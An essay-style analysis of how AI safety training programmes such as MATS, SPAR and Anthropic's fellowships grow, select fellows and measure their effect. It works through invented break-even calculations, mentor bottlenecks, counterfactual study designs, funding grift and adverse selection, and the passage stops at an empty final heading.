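The most direct way for growth to backfire is to recruit someone who then makes AI more powerful. From 2018 to 2020, Adam Scholl helped MIRI recruit at a series of workshops. Scholl's influence was especially clear with one participant, who had seemed uninterested in AI safety but decided during their conversations to work on it. A few months later, this person left a job outside machine learning to do capabilities research at OpenAI, and was still doing it when Scholl told the story in late 2025.

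Scholl calls this "paradoxical impact", by analogy with drugs that sometimes do the opposite of what was intended. A few hours of conversation with a recruiter may change what someone does for decades, though the recruiter learns little about their reasoning and can't control what they do next. Scholl also suspects that the people who are easiest to persuade may be the most confused about what would help, but guesses that the workshops still did more good than harm. Kidd replied that only about 2% of MATS alumni work on capabilities at leading AI companies, but accepted that joining some of the companies where alumni now go to do safety work may later look like a mistake.

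A few such people could outweigh a great many ordinary recruits. A commenter under Bergal's essay argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew, loosely speaking, out of earlier efforts to interest people in the dangers of AI. If they count as results of field-building, the commenter wrote, then it has probably done far more harm than good. Bergal answered that field-building must then also get credit for the whole movement concerned with catastrophic risk. She thinks that without that movement, the world would have faced the same dangers only a little later and much less prepared. She also expects future programmes to speed up AI much less than past ones may have, because so many other people and so much other money are now pushing it forward.

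It is also hard to say who counts as a safety hire. According to *What just happened?* (2026), alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI capabilities over the past decade, and the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning. If that is right, some of the people whom programmes list as successes should instead be counted as adding to capabilities work.

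### A break-even calculation

As an invented example, suppose that out of 100 trainees, 60 go into AI safety, 10 go into capabilities research and 30 do something else. If one safety hire does 1 unit of good and one capabilities hire does h units of harm, the programme's net effect is 60 − 10h. The programme therefore does good overall if one capabilities hire does less than six times as much harm as one safety hire does good.

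If only a tenth of the safety hires do useful work, the net effect becomes 6 − 10h, and the programme breaks even at h = 0.6. The programme would then be harmful overall if each capabilities hire did two thirds as much harm as a useful safety hire does good. A tenth is pessimistic, but some people in the field would not find it absurd. One commenter on Bergal's essay considers most current alignment research useless, and thinks the same of most work in any field. Another, replying to Kidd, warned that recruits tend to move from the real problem to an easier one that doesn't matter.

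In 2023 Kidd estimated that one more typical MATS participant in safety is worth 5 to 10 typical capabilities researchers, which puts h between 0.1 and 0.2. Kidd reasoned that safety research has more easy discoveries left, and that most capabilities researchers work on things like image generation, which have little to do with dangerous AI. With these values the invented programme has a net effect of 58 or 59 if all its safety hires are useful, and 4 or 5 if only a tenth are. Both results are positive, but a three- to sixfold error in h could reverse the second. Someone from MATS has since suggested, in a comment on Bergal's essay, that one safety researcher may offset about 100 capabilities researchers, though they also considered 10 reasonable. Neither estimate is based on data, and the gap between them suggests that nobody knows h to within a factor of ten.

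Kidd's estimate also concerns typical researchers, whereas the total harm depends on the average. Suppose nine of the ten capabilities hires have an h of 0.1, but the tenth helps found a leading AI company and has an h of 100. The typical hire is nearly harmless, but the ten together do 100.9 units of harm, and the programme's net effect is about −41. Rare successes matter just as much to the programme's benefits. Marius Hobbhahn told Bergal that Apollo Research would definitely not exist without MATS, and an organisation like that could be worth dozens of ordinary hires.

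The calculation should also count only the people whose careers the programme changed. Kidd believes that most MATS participants would have worked in AI anyway, since the typical participant was already a graduate student in machine learning or a related subject. When such a person takes a capabilities job, the programme adds little harm. When the programme persuades someone to choose safety over capabilities, the benefit is 1 for the safety work plus h for the harm avoided. Scholl's recruit came from outside machine learning, so the workshop probably added the full harm of that hire. The lower half of the following table assumes that half of the safety hires and eight of the ten capabilities hires would have taken the same kind of job without the programme.

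| Assumptions | Useful safety hires | Capabilities hires | Break-even h | Net effect if h = 0.2 | Net effect if h = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hires count, all safety work useful | 60 | 10 | 6 | 58 | 40 |
| All hires count, a tenth of safety work useful | 6 | 10 | 0.6 | 4 | −14 |
| Only added hires count, all safety work useful | 30 | 2 | 15 | 29.6 | 26 |
| Only added hires count, a tenth of safety work useful | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.6 | −1 |

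MATS has real figures for part of this. About 80% of its alumni work on AI safety, according to Kidd, and the MATS commenter under Bergal's essay put the ratio of safety to capabilities jobs at eight to one. Out of 100 alumni, 80 would therefore work in safety and 10 in capabilities, so the break-even h is 8. (The 2% that Kidd gave Scholl covers only the leading companies.) But 22 of the 80 work at for-profit companies. A critic who thinks their work mostly helps the companies sell better models would count those 22 as capabilities workers. That leaves 58 in safety and 32 in capabilities, and the break-even h falls to 1.8.

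### Why the staff ratio is a poor substitute

Nobody knows h, and the ratio of capabilities staff to safety staff is a poor substitute because it can improve even when the added people do net harm. A commenter under Bergal's essay imagined 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If MATS sent 500 people into each group, the ratio would improve from 10:1 to 7:1. But the net effect of those 1,000 people is 500 − 500h, which is positive only if h is below 1.

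The ratio can improve even when a programme sends most of its trainees into capabilities research. Suppose 20 out of 100 go into safety and 80 into capabilities. The ratio moves from 10:1 to about 9.9:1, but the programme does harm if h is above 0.25. With these starting numbers, the ratio improves whenever more than one trainee enters safety for every ten who enter capabilities. Anyone who judges a programme by the ratio is therefore assuming that h is 0.1. If the safety field doubled to 2,000 people, they would be assuming that h is 0.2, although nobody would have learned anything new about the harm.

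The ratio works in one case, where the good done by the safety field rises with the logarithm of its size and the harm done by capabilities research rises with the logarithm of its own size at the same rate. Each new person in a field one tenth as large then matters ten times as much, so h is 0.1. Kidd's point that safety has more easy discoveries left is an informal version of this idea. But there is no particular reason to think the two rates are equal. Harm may also depend on speed. If 500 extra capabilities researchers bring dangerous AI forward by a month, everybody has one month less to prepare, whatever the ratio is.

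### Short and long timelines

In AI safety, "timelines" are estimates of how long it will be until AI transforms the world. They matter because recruiting takes time now and adds research only later. Suppose an organiser gives up half a year of her own research to recruit one person who would not otherwise have joined the field. He starts useful work after a year and is then a fifth as productive as she is. If T years remain in which the work can make a difference, he contributes the equivalent of 0.2 × (T − 1) years of her work. This equals the half-year she gave up when T = 3.5. With two years left, she would contribute more by doing her own research, but with seven years left, recruiting him adds the equivalent of 1.2 years of her work.

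Bergal thinks that most field-building looks very good even on very short timelines, because many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. If the recruit in this example needed only six months, the organiser would break even at T = 3. But Bergal accepts that short timelines weaken the case for working with high-school students.

A commenter who expects transformative AI in 2028 guessed that perhaps half of the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems as researchers. If a recruit has only an even chance of being useful, the organiser's break-even point rises from 3.5 years to 6. Another commenter replied that most of the field's effect comes from helping people understand the situation, not from research. The first commenter agreed that the worry applies much less to policy and communications. On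 short timelines, a programme therefore has more reason to recruit experienced professionals for policy and communications than to take students through a long research training.

Timelines also change how much dilution matters. In a 2023 memo, Kidd gave short timelines as a reason to have more teams working at once, because the existing ones may not have time to work through the problems one after another. MATS added, in a comment on a post Kidd published the same month, that longer timelines would favour slower and more careful research, given the risks of rapid growth. Over eight years, the field could grow tenfold at 33% a year, and each newcomer would still have three experienced colleagues. The decline in Habryka's story takes decades, but in the discussion of his essay he gave a median estimate of about seven years until truly transformative AI. On that schedule the field might not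 last long enough to decay as he describes, although he thinks the companies already influence it, and he also considers much longer timelines quite likely.

Most organisers are unsure how long they have. If the organiser in the example thinks two years and twelve years are equally likely, her expected gain is the average of 0.2 and 2.2 years of work, or 1.2 years, so she should recruit. Nearly all of that gain comes from the twelve-year case, in which a badly chosen recruit would also have more time to do damage.

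## Building a training pipeline

After choosing a pace of growth, an organiser has to decide where in the pipeline to add places. Each stage has an inflow of people who want to enter, a capacity, a pass rate (the share of entrants who finish ready for the next stage) and a cost per place. The number of people who get through a stage is the smaller of its inflow and its capacity, multiplied by its pass rate. No more people can finish the pipeline than can get through its narrowest stage, so adding places at any other stage costs money without increasing the number who finish.

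### How the narrowest stage sets output

In the invented pipeline below, 3,000 people a year want to take an introductory course, and employers have 90 junior research jobs to fill.

| Stage | Want to enter | Places | Pass rate | Pass | Cost per place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory course | 3,000 | 2,000 | 50% | 1,000 | $200 |
| Part-time project | 1,000 | 600 | 50% | 300 | $2,000 |
| Full-time fellowship | 300 | 100 | 80% | 80 | $60,000 |

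All 80 graduates find jobs, and ten jobs stay unfilled. If the organisers open the course to all 3,000 people, 1,500 will pass it, but there are still only 600 project places and 100 fellowships, so employers still hire 80. If they double the fellowship instead, it produces 160 graduates for 90 jobs. The extra 100 places cost $6 million and add ten hires, or $600,000 per hire, whereas the first 100 places cost $75,000 per hire. A funder who divided the fellowship's whole budget by all 90 hires would get about $133,000 per hire, and might well conclude that the expansion was worth the money.

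Some of the 70 graduates without jobs will apply to another fellowship and take places that newcomers would otherwise fill. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, found that over 10% went on to a second one. A second fellowship can help someone who needs more training, but it can also hide a shortage of jobs, because the first programme can still count them as working in the field.

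### Mentors as the narrowest stage

A programme can rent more desks within weeks, but a researcher needs years of experience to supervise others well. If 50 mentors each spend four hours a week with fellows, each fellow in a cohort of 100 gets two hours a week. If the programme admits 150, each gets an hour and twenty minutes. If the pass rate drops from 80% to 50% as a result, the programme will produce 75 researchers instead of 80, despite paying for 50 more places.

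The size of that drop is invented, but the employers whom John Teichman interviewed for MATS also warned that supervision suffers when a senior researcher takes on too many juniors. They said the best evidence about a candidate is having worked with them, or a recommendation from a trusted colleague who has. A mentor who has barely seen a fellow can't write that recommendation, so an overcrowded fellowship probably makes even its good fellows harder to hire. A few larger employers could have supervised more people, but internal rules fixed their headcount.

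Many people want to be mentors. For its winter 2024–25 programme, MATS received applications from 87 prospective mentors, who together wanted 223 fellows, but it expected to take 80. Another 115 people applied to mentor the following summer. MATS accepted every mentor who applied for summer 2022, but only 27% of those who applied for winter 2026.

MATS asked 12 advisers from nonprofits, AI companies, think tanks and funders to rate prospective mentors from 1 to 10. The median applicant got ratings from four advisers. MATS generally accepted anyone with an average of 7 or more, and chose some of those between 5 and 7 to keep a range of research areas. Some of the chosen mentors took fewer fellows than MATS had offered them, so it turned to its waiting list, but it still finished with 77 fellows instead of 80. MATS is therefore short of mentors whom the advisers rate highly, and it could expand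 by accepting lower ratings. It could test the effect of doing so by checking whether fellows whose mentors scored between 5 and 7 do worse than the rest.

Programs have other ways to get more from the same mentors. At MATS, research managers meet most fellows and mentors every week to discuss research strategy and clear obstacles, which leaves mentors more time for questions that only an expert can answer. MATS also went from two cohorts a year to three in 2026 to expand its capacity. If the same mentors teach in all three, they supervise 50% more fellows each year but have less time for their own research.

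### How MATS chooses fellows

Until 2026, each MATS mentor or group of mentors mostly reviewed its own applicants. MATS reviewed applications centrally for the first time for the summer 2026 cohort. The figures below come from MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of its selection data. About 2,200 people applied. A language model removed those who clearly fell short, and a model then scored the rest against written criteria. For experimental research, half of the score came from research skills, 35% from technical skills and 15% from soft skills. Roughly the top 600 could then apply to particular mentors, who ranked them. MATS made about 120 offers and put 63 people on a waiting list.

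The procedure for winter 2027 is similar. All applicants take a 20-minute reasoning test, and those who want to do experimental work may also take tests of coding and research taste, the ability to tell which questions are worth pursuing. Mentors can add their own interviews and work tests. A matching process then combines the mentors' rankings with the applicants' preferences.

MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* checked how well the summer 2026 scores matched the mentors' choices. When it compared an applicant whom at least one mentor ranked with one whom no mentor ranked, the ranked applicant had the higher score 82% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. Much of that agreement was automatic, because mentors saw very few applicants from below the cut-off. Among applicants who reached the mentors, the figure was 68%.

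A score that agrees with mentors' choices may still fail to identify good researchers. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared three earlier cohorts' applications with the ratings mentors gave those fellows during the programme. The application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in the three cohorts. Each comparison covered only 55 to 67 fellows, so some of that may be due to chance. Applicants with higher marks on CodeSignal, a standard coding test, were more likely to get in, but their marks had almost no relation to their later ratings. The test may still be useful, because most applicants with poor marks never got in, so mentors never rated them.

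### When applications grow faster than places

MATS's acceptance rate fell from 33% to 4.3% in three years, and it will keep falling if the growth rates in Ryan Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* hold. If fellowship applications grow by a factor of 1.8 a year and places grow only as fast as the number of trained researchers, by a factor of 1.25, each year's acceptance rate will be 69% (1.25/1.8) of the previous year's. A rate of 4.3% would fall to 3.0% after one year and 2.1% after two.

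The acceptance rate fell less by summer 2026 than Kidd's growth rates implied. The 4.3% rate counts everyone who entered the first stage of the application, but Kidd says about 7% of those who completed every stage got in. Kidd's growth rates would have lowered that 7% to 4.9%, whereas the 2026 rate was 5.4%, based on about 120 offers. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that completed applications rose from 1,454 in summer 2025 (cohort 8) to 2,210 in summer 2026 (cohort 10). They grew by a factor of about 1.5 in that year, compared with Kidd's 1.8, and by 37% a year over the two years from summer 2024.

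Some of the growth in applications comes from repeat applicants. In summer 2026, 569 MATS applicants, about 26%, had applied to the program before. Because rejected applicants can reapply, application counts may exaggerate how fast interest in the field is growing.

The larger pool may not have given MATS better fellows. Kidd reported a rise in mentors' ratings, but the 2026 analysis found that average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in the four cohorts before summer 2026, with no visible trend. The improvement may have come earlier, or mentors may grade each fellow against others they have supervised recently. Either way, MATS has little reason to spend money attracting more applicants of the kind it already gets.

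### Comparing programme designs

Programmes differ in how much of a mentor's time they use and how much a mentor can learn about each participant.

| Programme | Format | Length | Pay | Intake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR | Remote, part-time | About 3 months | None | About 300 in one 2025 round |
| MATS | Residential, full-time | 10–12 weeks | $6,400 a month, plus housing and meals | About 120 in summer 2026 |
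| Anthropic Fellows | Inside a company | 4 months | $3,850 a week | More than 200 since early 2025 |
| Anthropic Residency | Inside a company, for senior people | 6 weeks to 6 months | $350,000–$500,000 a year equivalent | First round closed in November 2026 |

SPAR's remote format makes it cheap to expand. It took about three times as many people as MATS in 2025 because, as Kidd explained, it pays no stipends and accepts part-timers. Participants can find out whether they like research before they leave a job, and mentors can live anywhere. Kidd would bet that the average SPAR participant has much less impact on research than the average MATS fellow, but acknowledges that such a gap could have many other causes. SPAR takes people at an earlier stage, so it may do its job well even if Kidd is right.

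MATS fellows work full-time alongside each other, with mentors from many organisations. On technical tracks, a winter 2027 place costs up to $67,200 in stipend and computing, not counting housing, meals and staff. Fellows can apply for a 6- to 12-month extension, and more than 80% of those who apply get one, compared with 72% (36 of 50) in 2024. MATS therefore does most of its selecting at entry, before anyone has watched the applicants work.

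Some employers Teichman interviewed found three months too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. Others suggested four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but produce less research. A programme that takes 120 fellows for 12 weeks provides 1,440 fellow-weeks. It could use the same total to try out 240 people for four weeks and keep the best 60 for another eight. It would assess twice as many people, but only half as many would complete a full project.

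The Anthropic Fellows Program has grown from a pilot for 10 to 15 people in under two years. Each four-month place costs about $127,000, of which roughly $67,000 is the stipend and $60,000 is computing. Fellows work with Anthropic's researchers on the company's research priorities, which gives it four months to assess people it might hire. Anthropic says that over 35% of past fellows joined it to work full-time on safety. That hiring rate is a disadvantage for a funder who worries that AI companies already have too much influence over safety research. Anthropic also says that over 65% of past fellows have published their work, while an earlier advertisement said that over 80% had produced papers. The lower figure could mean that newer fellows are weaker, but they have also had less time to publish.

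The Anthropic Residency is the only one of the four aimed at the shortage of senior people. Anthropic wants professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and very experienced engineers, and does not require a background in machine learning. It argues that choosing and framing problems now matters most in AI research, and that these people can often already do this. Anthropic pays a resident $175,000 to $250,000 for six months, roughly the pay of three Anthropic fellows. But a professor who has supervised doctoral students might soon be able to supervise three junior researchers every year, while three new fellows would each need a supervisor. This depends on residents learning the field quickly and staying in it, and the programme is too new to show whether they will.

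Some fellowships at safety-minded companies are not safety training. Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* post pays philosophers, economists, lawyers and other experts $100,000 to $167,000 for four months to test and improve how well the company's model Claude reasons in their fields. Some of them may work on AI safety questions, but making Claude better at law or economics is capabilities research, and counting places for that work would overstate the amount of safety training available.

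### What fellows learn to work on

A programme also influences what the next researchers will study, because fellows usually work on their mentors' subjects. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, December 2026) analysed the projects and mentor streams that MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp had listed publicly, and labelled each with its research themes. Garg treats each project as an experienced researcher's bet on what is worth doing. Counting projects may not show how many fellows work on each theme, though, because one mentor may take five fellows and another only one.

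Of the 77 fellows in MATS's winter 2024–25 program, 31% worked on overseeing and controlling AI systems, 23% on interpretability, 22% on evaluations, 13% on the theory of how agents behave and interact, and 10% on governance. The choice of mentors had already changed the mix. Interpretability researchers made up 28% of mentor applicants but only 18% of those accepted, while the share working on oversight and control rose from 21% to 29%. The narrowest stage of the pipeline can also differ by subject. For example, a fellowship may have room for 20 interpretability researchers in a year when employers want to hire five, but too few places for people who can run evaluations.

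### What happened to alumni

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of the respondents, 49% had a job or internship in AI alignment or control, 29% did alignment research independently, and one person (1.4%) worked on capabilities. The first two groups make up 78% of respondents. About 85 alumni did not reply, so the share of all alumni doing such work could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the non-respondents did, to 90%, if all of them did.

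*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says Kidd's later figure of 80% covers people who took part before 2025, and doubts that fellowships in general do much better. In August 2026 MATS had 631 alumni and reported that 75% of those who graduated before 2026 were working in AI safety or security. It also said 10% of alumni had co-founded active AI safety start-ups. The fall from 80% to 75% may not be a real decline, because the newer figure includes people who graduated in 2025 and had less time to find work.

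MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer, so the results are an upper bound. The employment figures also look wrong. In one cohort, 94% of respondents supposedly worked at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a leading AI company. The answers about how MATS had helped are more useful. Respondents most often mentioned increased skill (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21).

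### Measuring counterfactual effect

A placement rate measures how many alumni work in the field, but a funder needs to know how many work there because of the programme. If 75 of a programme's 100 alumni have safety jobs, but 60 of them would have found such jobs anyway, the programme has added 15 people. Another programme that places only 40 out of 100, 10 of whom would have entered the field anyway, has added 30. The more selective a programme is, the more its placement rate can mislead, because the programme chooses people who were already likely to succeed. MATS applicants, for example, need some tangible research output in practice, according to *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, The Cognitive Revolution's early 2026 interview with Kidd.

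*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* lists counterfactual impact as the hardest question for users of its data, but offers no method for answering it. Organisers could follow the applicants just above and just below the admission line, a method economists call a regression discontinuity design. If the two groups were nearly equal when they applied, a later difference between them is probably due to the programme. Organisers would ask all applicants for permission to contact them later, and decide in advance what to measure. After one, two and three years, they would record who works on safety, on capabilities or on neither. Researchers who don't know which applicants were admitted would judge samples of their work.

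A study of the MATS fellowship's effect would do better to compare the last people in the mentors' rankings who received offers with the first on the waiting list. MATS also had a clear cut-off at about 600 applicants in summer 2026, but people just above it hardly ever received an offer, so comparing them with people just below it would show almost nothing about the fellowship. Some people on the waiting list will get a place later. The study should still count them in the waiting-list group, because moving them would leave that group with only the people no mentor chose.

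One cohort would give a rough answer. Suppose 60 people on each side of the admission cutoff reply, and 75% of those with offers work on safety after two years, against 55% of the others. The difference would be 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 37. MATS now runs three cohorts a year, and combining three of this size would narrow the interval to between 10 and 30. The organisers would have to try as hard to find the rejected applicants as to find the fellows, since those who left the field are probably the least likely to reply.

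A lottery would be more reliable. Mentors could name the applicants they would be equally happy to take, and MATS could choose among them at random. The programme would lose little, since by its own analysis, fine ranking among the best applicants is largely guesswork. Either study would measure the effect on borderline applicants, and could miss a rare fellow who goes on to found an important organisation. But a funder deciding whether to pay for 20 more places needs to know the effect on borderline applicants, because they would fill those places. Many rejected applicants will join another fellowship, so the study would measure the benefit of MATS over their other options, which may be smaller than its benefit over no training at all.

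Even assigning fellowship places by lottery would not show whether the field gained researchers overall. Suppose 20 equally good applicants want the same ten jobs, and ten of them win fellowship places. Eight fellows and two of the others get the jobs. The measured effect would be 60 percentage points, although employers would have hired ten people without the fellowship too. Alumni who credit MATS with a stronger CV or a mentor's reference may be describing this advantage over other candidates. To detect it, researchers could ask employers to name their second choice for each job and say whether they would otherwise have hired that person. If the answer is usually yes, the fellowship has added only the difference in quality between the two candidates, and more fellowship places will not add researchers until employers create more jobs.

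## Stating which motives matter and why

An AI safety fellowship can fill its places with able people and still fail if they go on to work on something else. To prevent this, organisers often tell selectors to look for "passion" or "alignment", which leaves each selector to guess whom to turn away. Organisers would do better to name the harm they fear and then ask which motives make it likely.

### Six motives and the harm feared from each

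| Motive | What the person wants | Harm feared |
|---|---|---|
| Mission motivation | Safer AI, for its own sake | Breaking ordinary rules for the sake of the cause |
| Curiosity | To understand something difficult | Following an interesting question into capabilities research |
| Career ambition | Better jobs later | Leaving for a capabilities job once the CV is good enough |
| Desire for status | Admiration from peers | Choosing easy problems that lead to publications |
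| Need for income | A secure living | Telling funders what they want to hear so that they renew the grant |
| Grift | Money or influence, by misrepresenting aims or results | Misusing the money and hiding it |

Most people have several of these motives. A fellow may want AI to go well, enjoy the mathematics, need to repay a student loan and hope for a job at a famous company. While these motives all lead her to the same project, nobody can tell which one drives her. This only matters when they conflict, for example when a capabilities team offers her three times her salary. A careerist would usually take the offer, and it wouldn't be dishonest to do so.

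Grift is a behavior, and any of the other five motives can lead to it. *Incoming money integrity and collective action problems*, a 2026 post by someone who works with major donors, describes charities that present a chicken welfare project as a climate project because the donor cares about the climate. The people who do this may want nothing for themselves, but they still mislead a donor to get money.

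A programme's own rewards can also cause the harm. One MATS mentor observed that fellows' careers benefit most from projects that outsiders can easily judge, even when mentors want fellows to spend their time thinking carefully. Even fellows who care a great deal about the mission need a next job, so they have a reason to choose the easy, publishable problem. An organiser who sees many shallow projects should check what the programme rewards before blaming the applicants.

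### Adverse selection

Adverse selection happens when an offer disproportionately attracts people whom the offerer would turn away if they knew those people's hidden traits. The economist George Akerlof explained it in 1970 with the market for used cars. Suppose buyers would pay $10,000 for a good car and $4,000 for a defective one, known as a lemon. Owners would sell a good car for at least $8,000 and a lemon for at least $3,000, and only they know which kind they have. If 20% of the cars are lemons, the average car is worth $8,800 to a buyer, so good cars still sell. If 40% are lemons, the average car is worth only $7,600, so the owners of good cars keep them, even though most of the cars are good. Buyers then realise that only lemons are for sale and offer at most $4,000.

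A grant applicant also knows things that the funder doesn't, such as how hard she will work on the project and what job offer would make her drop it. Funders who grow suspicious usually ask for longer forms, make smaller first grants and take more time to decide, whereas suspicious car buyers offer a lower price. A researcher with a good offer from a company is then likely to give up, while someone with a practised pitch and no other offers will fill in the forms.

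Fellowships can suffer from adverse selection simply by becoming well known. Suppose 100 people apply to a new fellowship because they care about its mission and another 100 because it would look good on a CV. A few years later the fellowship is famous, and the numbers are 300 and 900. Mission-motivated applicants have tripled, but their share of the pool has dropped from half to a quarter. Whether the mix of fellows changes too depends on how well selectors can tell the two groups apart.

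Habryka's *Paranoia* (2025) points out that car buyers can easily guard against dishonest sellers by paying for an inspection, which adds only the inspection fee to the price. This fails if dishonest sellers also run the inspection business and the agency that certifies inspectors, a problem to which Habryka thinks nobody has a clear solution. In AI safety, the inspectors are referees, mentors and earlier programmes. Some of them gain when their alumni do well, so their recommendations deserve some caution.

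A commenter under *The funding conversation we left unfinished* argued that a funder's biggest gains often come from untested people in neglected areas, where the funder knows least and applicants can most easily game the process. The commenter would ask applicants to show that they have already done something useful on the problem that others had not. Some funders avoid being gamed by taking no applications and giving only to people they know or find themselves. This protects them from strangers who merely pitch well, but they also miss strangers who would do good work.

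### Whether free spending invites grift

People in the effective altruism movement argued about this in 2022. The movement tries to find the ways of using money and time that do the most good, and it has funded much of AI safety. By then it had suddenly become much richer, largely through Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. One post that April described people boasting online that they had pretended to care about a cause to get a grant.

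In May 2022, Ben Kuhn made the most detailed argument, which is that grifters compete for power as well as money. If they only took half of the money, he wrote, the movement would lose half of its effect, which would be bad but bearable. In a competition for power, however, someone who cares only about getting ahead will usually beat someone who also cares about the work. Grifters also prefer colleagues who will not expose them, and they distort the information that reaches the people above them. Honest people dislike working in such a place and leave. Without countermeasures, Kuhn expected the share of grift to end up closer to 100% than to 50%.

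Kuhn based this on what happens in large companies. At one, several senior people signed a memo warning that promoting a certain manager would be a disaster. The company denied the promotion that round but approved it in the next. Kuhn had much less evidence about effective altruism. He had heard second-hand that people could get money by saying a few of the right words, and had met one grantee who admitted that their project hardly served the donors' stated aims, though Kuhn expected it to do a lot of good anyway. He could remember the movement expelling only one grifter, the organisation Intentional Insights.

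Commenters replied that funders ask for results before they renew a grant, and that a determined swindler could make more money elsewhere. One thought that grift could plausibly approach 25% of spending, but not 100%. Another pointed out that many grifters begin as honest people. When some of their projects fail, they misrepresent the results slightly to look successful, and then do it more. Selectors cannot screen out such people when they apply, because they have not yet done anything wrong. The discussion largely stopped when FTX collapsed that November. Bankman-Fried, a donor to the movement, had committed fraud. This was the movement's worst case of misused money, and no applicant screening would have caught it.

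The question has returned with Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026. About half of its staff take part in a scheme to donate shares, which the company matches. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports an estimate that, at $95 a share, employees have pledged about $23 billion and Anthropic's match would add roughly $53 billion. If only 2% of that money went to AI safety, the field would get about $1.5 billion, more than four times what Coefficient Giving committed in 2025. Anthropic's seven co-founders have also pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, but these pledges are not legally binding.

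Little of this money has arrived. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, and that global health and animal welfare charities are also hoping for some of the money. The share price had fallen below $88 by 23 November. Expanding a programme now in expectation of these gifts would be a considerable risk.

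*Incoming money integrity* warns that dishonest pitches will make donors warier, and that they will give less in later years as a result. Its author thinks most Anthropic staff would rather give through funds whose managers they trust than judge charities themselves. A commenter agreed that giving through funds would mean much less grift, but also expected less experimentation, because a few dozen people with similar views would control most of the money.

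Sincere organisations that avoid offending their donors may be a greater danger than grifters. A commenter under *The funding conversation we left unfinished* worried more about them than about a student who feigns interest to get a free trip. Such organisations might, for example, stop arguing in public for a pause in AI development. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (March 2026) reports that Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, expects its employees could become a major source of donations for nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims. METR refuses such money, but several other safety nonprofits had published no policy on gifts from AI company employees. Selecting for mission motivation would not stop organisations from deferring to donors, because a director who cares about the mission also wants to keep her organisation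 alive. Limiting how much an organisation takes from such donors might help.

### Kidd and Habryka on whether standards can hold

In a November 2025 exchange under Ryan Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders*, Oliver Habryka disputed Kidd's claim that grantmakers and later programmes can simply reject weak candidates. Habryka replied that they can't, because the people they turn away think they deserve the field's money and jobs, and so become adversaries. He said these people learn what selectors look for and imitate it, which makes nearly every source of information about applicants less reliable. In the worst case, capable groups of them try to worsen the field's judgement so that they can get in. He compared this to the pressure on elite universities to lower admission standards and inflate grades.

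Kidd said this did not match what had happened at MATS, which had raised its bar with every programme for four years. Kidd felt little pressure from rejected applicants to lower it, but acknowledged that the pressure might come later or affect the field as a whole. Kidd considered it undesirable but not fatal even at universities, and thought AI safety was far from that point.

This astonished Habryka. He thought the typical fellow had obviously been getting worse, so he concluded that something must be badly wrong with how MATS evaluates people. Flawed evaluations did not surprise him, since MATS is the main target for anyone trying to get past the field's tests.

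Kidd then cited MATS's falling acceptance rate and its rising scores and mentor ratings. Habryka answered that the discussion already assumed a falling acceptance rate, because the rate falls as more people try to get in, whether or not the tests still work. Only a rising rate would have counted against his view. He was more interested in the mentors' ratings and wondered how each mentor's ratings had changed. He guessed that the average had risen because MATS had added mentors who wanted little besides machine-learning skill and had become good at finding applicants with that skill. Kidd agreed that this was basically correct.

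Habryka is right about the acceptance rate. Suppose a programme fills 100 places at random from the applicants who pass a test, and 80% of suitable applicants pass.

| Year and pool | Applicants | Suitable applicants | Share of unsuitable applicants who pass | Acceptance rate | Share of fellows who are suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 300 | 100 | 10% | 33% | 80% |
| Later, same mix of applicants | 2,000 | 667 | 10% | 5% | 80% |
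| Later, more unsuitable applicants | 2,000 | 200 | 10% | 5% | 47% |
| Later, and they have learned the test | 2,000 | 200 | 20% | 5% | 31% |

The acceptance rate is 5% in all three later cases, but the share of suitable fellows ranges from 31% to 80%. Choosing the best of those who pass would raise these shares only if the selectors could tell who was best.

Kidd's other figures are also inconclusive. A later MATS analysis found no trend in average mentor ratings over four cohorts, and coding scores can rise without any change in what fellows care about. But Habryka had no count to support his claim that half of the fellows could not explain why AI might be an existential risk (a threat to human survival), and he did not describe a case of rejected applicants working to defeat MATS's tests. About a quarter of MATS's summer 2026 applicants had applied before. That gave many people a chance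 to learn the tests, but they may also have become better researchers since then.

The most direct comparison comes from the participant in the fourth and eighth cohorts, who guessed that quality had slipped slightly. In the eighth cohort, this participant polled fellows about Eliezer Yudkowsky's new book on the dangers of superhuman AI. A significant minority seemed to have ordered it before publication, which the participant took as a sign of serious interest. The participant also wrote that people who were strongly convinced of the danger had been the exception in both cohorts. One person's memory of two cohorts makes it less likely that quality rose or fell dramatically, but it cannot establish or explain a trend.

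A real decline in commitment could have causes other than applicants defeating the tests. Another commenter suggested that the first cohorts drew on people who had been interested in AI safety for years, and that their share was bound to fall once most of them had taken part. Ratings from the same mentors over many cohorts, and records of what fellows did in the following years, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

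A commenter who works in field-building noted that investment banks and trading firms also attract many applicants who prepare for the tests, and still seem to do fine. But these firms learn much sooner than safety organisations whether a recruit was worth hiring. A very high bar can also encourage cheating. A commenter on Kuhn's post argued that a company that hires only the top scorers may end up with people who looked up the questions beforehand. If any solid performer can get in, honest applicants have less reason to rehearse.

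### Whether motive should count at all

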